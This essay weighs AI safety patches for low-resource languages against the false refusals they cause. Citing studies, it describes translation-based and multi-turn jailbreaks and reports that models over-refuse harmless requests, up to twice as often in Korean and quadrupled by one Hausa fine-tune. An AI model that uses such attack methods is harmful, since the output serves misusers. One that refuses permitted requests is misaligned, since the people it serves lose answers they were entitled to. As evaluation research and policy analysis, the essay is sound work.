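Companies seldom publish their reasons for accepting the cost, so this argument is a reconstruction:

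1. Anyone with a translation program can put a harmful request into a language in which the model has weak safeguards.
2. Severe misuse harms everyone, including the people who speak that language.
3. A patch reduces severe misuse.
4. The cost to harmless users is small enough to be worth bearing.

Anyone who accepts all four claims should accept the patch, so opponents need to say which claim is false. The answer may vary with the model, the language and the kind of harm.

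### How much of the attack gap remains

In small open models, refusals still carry over poorly from English. Dahir (2026), in *SomaliBench Eval*, found that four such models refused 83% to 100% of harmful requests in English but only 5% to 60% in Somali. Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, measured the internal refusal signal that harmful English requests produce in three models. Harmful requests in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili produced less than 10% of that signal in every model, except for Swahili in Llama, which reached 27%. Oppong and colleagues caution that larger models may behave differently.

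A model that fails to refuse has not necessarily helped the attacker, however. Dahir's counts show the difference.

| Replies to 100 harmful requests | Answered, English | Answered, Somali | Refused, Somali | Unclear, Somali |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 0 | 12 | 7 | 81 |
| Aya 23 | 17 | 4 | 5 | 91 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 4 | 4 | 25 | 71 |
| Gemma 2 | 0 | 10 | 60 | 30 |

Together, the four models answered 21 harmful requests in English and 30 in Somali. Only nine of the Somali answers were coherent passages, all from Gemma. The rest included technical text full of code, which might work even if the Somali around it is poor, but an attacker who used these models in Somali would mostly have got gibberish.

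Tests of larger and commercial models have had mixed results. *Helpful to a Fault* (Talokar, Tarun and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents, models that carry out tasks with software tools, could be misused in multi-turn conversations in seven languages. Language made no clear difference for GPT-5.1. Compared with English, Gemini 3 Flash was easier to misuse in French, Ukrainian and Urdu, while Alibaba's Qwen3-Next was harder to misuse in Hindi and Telugu. *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages* (Marx and Dunaiski, 2026) tested older commercial models in four African languages. Translating a harmful request seldom worked on its own, and in longer conversations attacks in English worked about as well as attacks in those languages, or better.

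*ROK-FORTRESS* (Lee, Maurya and colleagues, 2026) found that five commercial models complied with plain harmful requests an average of 4.5 percentage points less often in Korean than in English, while five open models complied 6.0 points more often. Open models also differ greatly from one another. In tests by Neuwinger and colleagues, a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model answered 0.2% of harmful requests translated into Bengali, Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama answered 14.0%, and the 32-billion-parameter Olmo answered 25.1%.

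These results are compatible, because Telugu and Korean have far more digital text than Somali or Twi. The claim that anyone with a translator can get harmful help is still true of some open models, but it looks much weaker for the commercial models tested, at least for plain requests in the languages studied. None of these studies tested a commercial model from 2026 in a language with as little digital text as Twi, so the gap there could still be large.

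### What a patch prevents

Misuse that leads to something like a pandemic harms everyone, but most requests that models are supposed to refuse are less serious. In the collection that Lee and colleagues used, 389 of 1,235 tasks (31%) concern chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive threats. In Dahir's Somali test, 15 of 100 requests concern such weapons, not counting conventional explosives. The rest cover subjects such as fraud, hate speech and stolen personal data. These crimes have victims, who may include Hausa speakers, but a phishing email sent to an office in Ohio doesn't harm everyone. The danger of a pandemic can justify a patch against requests about pathogens, but it doesn't justify being as strict with requests about forged receipts.

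A patch also prevents less misuse if attackers have other options, such as trying another language, choosing a weaker model, or persisting in English. Talokar and colleagues scored how much of a harmful task each agent completed, on a scale from 0 to 100. Spreading the task over several turns raised Qwen3-Next's average score in English from 35 to 73, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 16 to 32. An attacker who knows this method loses little if a company blocks misuse in Telugu. The patch would still stop the people who give up after one refusal. But the fall in attack success in one language overstates the harm prevented, because it doesn't account for attackers who then try something else.

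Some patches hardly work in the languages where developers most need them. OpenAI's moderation filter lowered Qwen3-Next's scores on harmful tasks by 12.5% in English but only 2.4% in Telugu. A short safety instruction placed before the conversation lowered those scores by 38.9% in English and 36.7% in Telugu. It also lowered scores on harmless tasks, by 5.7% in English and 5.8% in Telugu. In this case, a patch greatly reduced misuse and made service slightly worse, by almost the same amount for both groups of speakers. The test is worth repeating in Somali, where a model may not follow the instruction as well.

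### Who can switch to another language

The harm of a false refusal depends on what the person can do next. Nearly all adult Welsh speakers can ask again in English, and a Catalan speaker can usually ask again in Spanish. They lose a minute or two and have less reason to use their own language online. Other people have no second language, including many who had little schooling, many older people and most young children. Some can speak a second language but not write it. Others could switch but don't know it would help.

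Suppose a patch blocks 60 of every 1,000 harmless requests, and two thirds of the people affected can ask again in English. The other 20 requests go unanswered. The average loss is much smaller than one would expect from the refusal rate, but it falls on people who can't switch to English and probably have fewer other sources of advice.

Unlike someone who speaks only Zulu, attackers who rely on translation can nearly always switch languages. Going back to English doesn't help them, since the model already refused their requests there, but they can try another weakly protected language.

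Lucas and colleagues add two longer-term harms. People who give up on their own language produce less text in it, which leaves future models with less to learn from. Others may move to services with weaker rules, so a patch could leave them less safe. The works Lucas and colleagues cite for these effects date from 2018 and 2019, before chatbots like ChatGPT existed. Both effects are plausible, but nobody seems to have measured whether chatbot refusals cause them.

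How much people lose also depends on how good the service was. Dahir gave the same four models 50 harmless prompts in Somali and judged the replies as a native speaker. Gemma's replies were helpful 32% of the time, Llama's and Aya's 2%, and Qwen's never. If Somali had been blocked altogether, Llama's users would have lost one helpful answer in fifty and Gemma's would have lost sixteen. A language-triggered refusal therefore does the least harm where the service is worst, and more harm as models improve. A company that introduced one for a weak model could do much more damage by keeping it for a better one.

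### The case against accepting the cost

The three arguments against accepting this burden are that it falls on people who are not attacking anyone, that models already serve these people worse, and that developers could protect everyone by better means. Lucas and colleagues come close to making all three. They argue that false refusals fall hardest on already marginalised people, and that safety should include the freedom to ask legitimate questions as well as protection from harm.

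The first part of the objection is weak on its own, because every safety measure burdens some innocent people, and English speakers get false refusals too. The objection is stronger when it concerns who bears the burden and who benefits. If a patch for Zulu stops someone in another country from building a weapon, everyone is safer, but only Zulu speakers lose answers.

Models can refuse too much even in a language with plenty of text. Lee and colleagues found that models refused harmless requests up to roughly twice as often in Korean as in English, and suggest that some models treat Korean itself as a sign of risk. However, when models did engage with harmful requests, most gave less harmful replies in Korean than in English, so the two languages differed in more than refusal rates.

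Both sides can appeal to the fact that models already serve minority-language speakers worse. A defender of the patch can say that people who get few useful answers have few to lose. A critic can say that each remaining answer matters more to them, and that a company should not use its own poor service as an excuse to make it worse. Both arguments have some merit. But if a patch removed five useful answers each from a Somali speaker who would have got 16 and an English speaker who would have got 45, the Somali speaker would lose nearly a third of their useful answers and the English speaker a ninth. If the Somali speaker also has no other source of advice, it's hard to see why the low starting point should count in the patch's favour.

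### Harm to the speakers themselves

Defenders can reply that unsafe answers also hurt these speakers. Deng and colleagues considered this risk when they tested harmful prompts from users who were not trying to evade safeguards. In *OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B Model and Safety Alignment Issues in a Low-Resource Language*, Inuwa-Dutse (2025) asked the model in Hausa about the health benefits of Fiya-Fiya, a common insecticide, and Shinkafar Bera, a rat poison. The model treated both as fit for people to eat. In a survey of 61 people, 98% knew that the products were toxic, and the rest had never heard of them.

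Stricter refusals probably would not have prevented this. The model mistook Fiya-Fiya for moringa leaves and Shinkafar Bera for an edible locust, and more refusal training would not make it refuse a question it interprets as one about leaves. Input translation might not help either, because "Shinkafar Bera" literally means "rat's rice", which sounds like food in English too. Inuwa-Dutse blames a lack of safety training in Hausa, but also says that "I don't know" would have been good enough. Fixing this would require improving the model's Hausa or training it to answer "I don't know" when it doesn't recognise a word.

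The survey shows how badly wrong the model was, but it also suggests that few adults in the area would have followed the advice. The danger is greater with less familiar products, where readers cannot spot a mistake.

The reply is stronger for requests that a model understands and should refuse, such as those for methods of self-harm. In Dahir's test, the refusal rate for self-harm requests was on average 73 points lower in Somali than in English, although there were only ten such prompts and many of the Somali replies were unclear. A patch that covers these requests may save the lives of people who speak the language, while one that covers only weapons protects them little more than it protects everyone else.

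### Whether better means are ready

Two remedies discussed earlier are to train on pairs of harmful and harmless requests and to use preference optimization. The review of 50 studies by Lemofouet and colleagues describes others. One method edits a small share of a model's weights. It lowered attack success in low-resource languages with a negligible effect on general reasoning, though false refusals may still have increased. The review also reports that training models to copy a stronger model's refusals raised attack success by up to 16.6 points, because some of the refusals were ambiguous. Filtering those out reduced the problem.

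Hausa should be a good language for trying such remedies, since it has many speakers and an active research community. In *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages*, Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026) trained a small Qwen model on Hausa safety data. They tested five versions on 500 harmful and 200 harmless prompts, using Google's Gemini to judge the responses.

| Version | Harmless requests refused | Helpfulness score, of 100 | Language quality of refusals, of 100 |
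|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 9.6% | 25.6 | 2.1 |
| Fine-tuned on 3,000 translations corrected by people | 40.5% | 18.0 | 23.8 |
| Same, then preference optimization | 11.0% | 25.5 | 2.3 |
| Fine-tuned on those plus 7,000 uncorrected translations | 24.5% | 26.0 | 35.0 |
| Same, then preference optimization | 11.0% | 23.5 | 3.6 |

All five versions, including the original, refused every harmful request. Lemofouet and colleagues conclude that the original model looked safe only because its Hausa was too poor for it to comply. So the test could not show any gain in safety, but it did show that fine-tuning on the corrected data alone quadrupled false refusals. Preference optimization brought them nearly back to the original level, but the refusals were again in very poor Hausa. A user who cannot understand a refusal won't know whether to reword the question or look for help elsewhere.

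Lucas and colleagues doubt that this kind of later training can ever close the gap. They point out that reward models, which score answers during some kinds of safety training, pick the better answer only 49% to 50% of the time in low-resource languages, no better than chance. They want developers to build safety into pretraining instead, and they credit safety context distillation with reducing harmful answers by 78% to 89%.

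Their own figures show that later training reduces harmful answers in low-resource languages, though less than in high-resource ones. Before safety training, Llama 2 gave harmful answers to 77.4% of harmful prompts in high-resource languages and 80.4% in low-resource ones. Afterwards, the rates were 35.6% and 57.0%. The gap grew from 3.0 to 21.4 points, even though the low-resource rate fell by 23.4 points. Lucas and colleagues acknowledge that some of their main figures come largely from one 2024 study and need independent replication.

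Lucas and colleagues' experiment with dialects of English supports the same conclusion. Safety filters were 82.8% accurate in standard American English and 67.1% accurate on average across 50 dialects. Fine-tuning on dialect examples raised accuracy to 97.4% and nearly eliminated the gap. The filters still missed harm more often in six dialects, by about six points, which the researchers take as evidence that later training can't fully make up for pretraining. They may be right, but narrowing the gap this much would still be a good result for a company.

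Better methods therefore exist for some languages, but they take time and data. Lucas and colleagues limit the first stage of their own plan to about 20 languages that many people already use with these systems. Speakers of smaller languages would have to wait. A critic can fairly say that the better methods would be ready if companies had paid for them earlier. Perhaps companies should start paying now, but they would still have to decide what to do this week about an attack that works.

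### Reporting both error rates

Lucas and colleagues propose that developers publish the attack success rate for each language and locality, along with the false refusal rate on requests that are legitimate under a community-defined policy. Developers would use matched prompts across languages and have fluent speakers check the results. They would test about 20 to 25 languages, including at least two from each level of text availability, and publish each language's gap with English and the largest gap. They would also have to disclose in the model card any language in which the model missed the required standard.

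Publishing the two figures together would make it harder to present a crude patch as a success. If companies published them at every update, readers could also compare a model before and after a patch. Companies would still need to count wrong-language and off-topic replies, which neither figure covers.

A company might object that publishing attack success rates helps attackers choose a language. The objection has some merit, but an attacker can find a weak language by trying a few dozen prompts, while an ordinary speaker has no easy way to discover how often a service wrongly refuses requests. The company could also publish the false refusal rates immediately and the attack success rates after a delay.

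A more basic objection is that universal safety standards are culturally imperialist, because they impose the values of a few rich countries on everyone else. In response, Lucas and colleagues would apply universal standards only to "global" harms, such as child sexual abuse material and instructions for weapons, and let communities define "local" harms, such as caste-based slurs. They would also use the false refusal rate to detect standards that suppress legitimate local speech. They add that without common standards, speakers of low-resource languages would be left exposed to the worst harms.

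This is a good answer for nerve gas, which no community wants its neighbours to make. It's less convincing for subjects on which people within a community disagree, such as contraception, blasphemy or a past massacre. Someone must decide who speaks for the community, and a government may claim that role most loudly. Lucas and colleagues are aware of this danger and cite a finding by Freedom House, a US nonprofit, that at least 22 countries require platforms to use automated moderation to remove disfavoured speech. Governments could use a locally defined standard for the same purpose.

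### Two requests compared

Consider two questions in Hausa. A chemistry student asks how nerve agents affect the body, and a parent asks how much paracetamol to give a two-year-old. Someone planning an attack might ask the first, and someone planning an overdose might ask the second. A patch that blocks such questions is worth its cost if

H × q > N × B,

where H is the harm if an attacker succeeds, q is the chance that the answer makes the difference, N is the number of harmless requests blocked per attack stopped, and B is the average loss to each person refused. The table uses N = 999, from the first bell-curve example. All the other numbers are invented too.

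| | Nerve agents | Dose of a medicine |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths if the attacker succeeds (H) | 10,000 | 1 |
| Chance that the answer makes the difference (q) | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Expected deaths prevented per attack stopped (H × q) | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| Chance that a refused harmless request leads to a death (B) | 0 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Expected deaths caused per attack stopped (N × B) | 0 | 0.01 |

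Blocking the questions about nerve agents prevents one death for about every 100,000 harmless questions refused. A student who is refused an answer is worse off but can look in a textbook, and many people would accept that trade. Blocking the questions about doses causes about ten deaths for every one it prevents. The two cases differ in how severe the misuse is and in how badly an innocent person needs the answer.

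The first case depends on how likely the answer is to make the difference, as well as on severity. If that chance is one in a billion, the patch prevents one death per 100 million questions refused and is much harder to defend. The chance may be very low for a small model that mostly produces gibberish in Somali, and could be far higher for a highly capable model that writes good Hausa.

The second case is different if the model often gives wrong doses in Hausa. Refusing might then save lives, but only because the model is inaccurate. The company should test the model's accuracy on medical questions in Hausa and, if it is poor, send people to a pharmacist or show a dosage table that someone has checked. It could not use attack success rates to decide whether to do this.

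### Middle positions

A company could apply strict limits only to the gravest harms. This fits the universal standards that Lucas and colleagues propose, although they don't discuss stricter limits for particular languages. Such limits could block few harmless requests. If one harmless request in 1,000 touches on mass-casualty weapons and the patch blocks half of those, speakers lose five answers in 10,000. Most of the people affected would be students, journalists, and farmers asking about toxic pesticides.

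These subjects are difficult to recognise in a language that the filter handles badly. Extra caution may also be directed at the wrong subjects. When Lee and colleagues used elaborate attacks, switching from English to Korean lowered the models' harm scores by 7.9 points for chemical, biological, nuclear and similar threats, but by 12.8 points for criminal activity. The models' caution increased no more for the gravest harms than for lesser ones, and perhaps less.

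A request's topic doesn't show precisely enough how dangerous it is. The Korean policy experts who set the weights for that test gave a weight of 1 to generic information, such as naming a chemical, and 3 to instructions for making a weapon. A strict limit could block the instructions and still allow the student's question. But the weights can't be used to decide whether a patch is worth the loss in service, because real harms differ by far more than a factor of three.

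Another compromise, reconstructed here rather than taken from a published proposal, is a restriction that expires. When someone discovers an attack in Twi, the company could restrict some Twi requests for three months while it collects data and trains a better filter. The restriction would then end unless new tests showed that the attack still worked and that the burden on harmless users remained acceptable. This answers the complaint that better methods aren't ready, because it gives the company a deadline for preparing them. It also prevents a restriction from lasting longer than the weakness that justified it, a real risk given how much attack success rates have changed since 2023.

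The obvious danger is that the company will renew the restriction automatically. If few of its customers speak Twi, it has little reason to spend money on a better filter, and renewal costs it almost nothing. An outsider, such as a regulator or a group of Twi speakers, therefore needs to be able to see the tests and object. If the attack involves mass-casualty weapons and still works after three months, even someone strongly opposed to the restriction might agree to extend it.

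Disclosure is less burdensome than either of these. Lucas and colleagues want companies to say which languages they support and how well, which is not yet standard practice, and they want regulators to require safety results for each language. A service could also tell users, in their own language, that it has restricted a subject and where else they might ask. That would help people who can switch to another language or go to a clinic, but not those who can't, so disclosure works better alongside a limit on how much patches may degrade service than as a substitute for one.

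The last position is to define harm together with the speakers concerned. Lemofouet and colleagues call for these speakers to take part in collecting data, and Lucas and colleagues argue that they can identify both local euphemisms that filters miss and harmless topics that models often refuse. For example, a Hausa speaker could have told OpenAI what Shinkafar Bera is. Lucas and colleagues also insist that communities should be able to refuse. They would let a community permit research on its language data but forbid commercial use, and they cite the Māori organisation Te Hiku Media, which kept control of its data, as a model.

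Local knowledge isn't enough on its own, because a community's list of harms has no effect until a developer has trained a model to act on it. Oppong and colleagues had native speakers rewrite harmful prompts to fit local culture, and the models' refusal signal was about as weak for these as for literal translations.

Who draws up the list also matters. In their Hausa experiment, Lemofouet and colleagues left out four categories of harm that they judged specifically Western or of little local importance: copyright, white-collar crime, animal abuse and violations of privacy. Some of the researchers work in northern Nigeria, so they know the region far better than a developer in California. But a Hausa speaker might disagree about privacy if a chatbot had revealed their phone number and address. In Dahir's Somali test, refusals fell furthest below their English level in the privacy category,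 by an average of 80 points.
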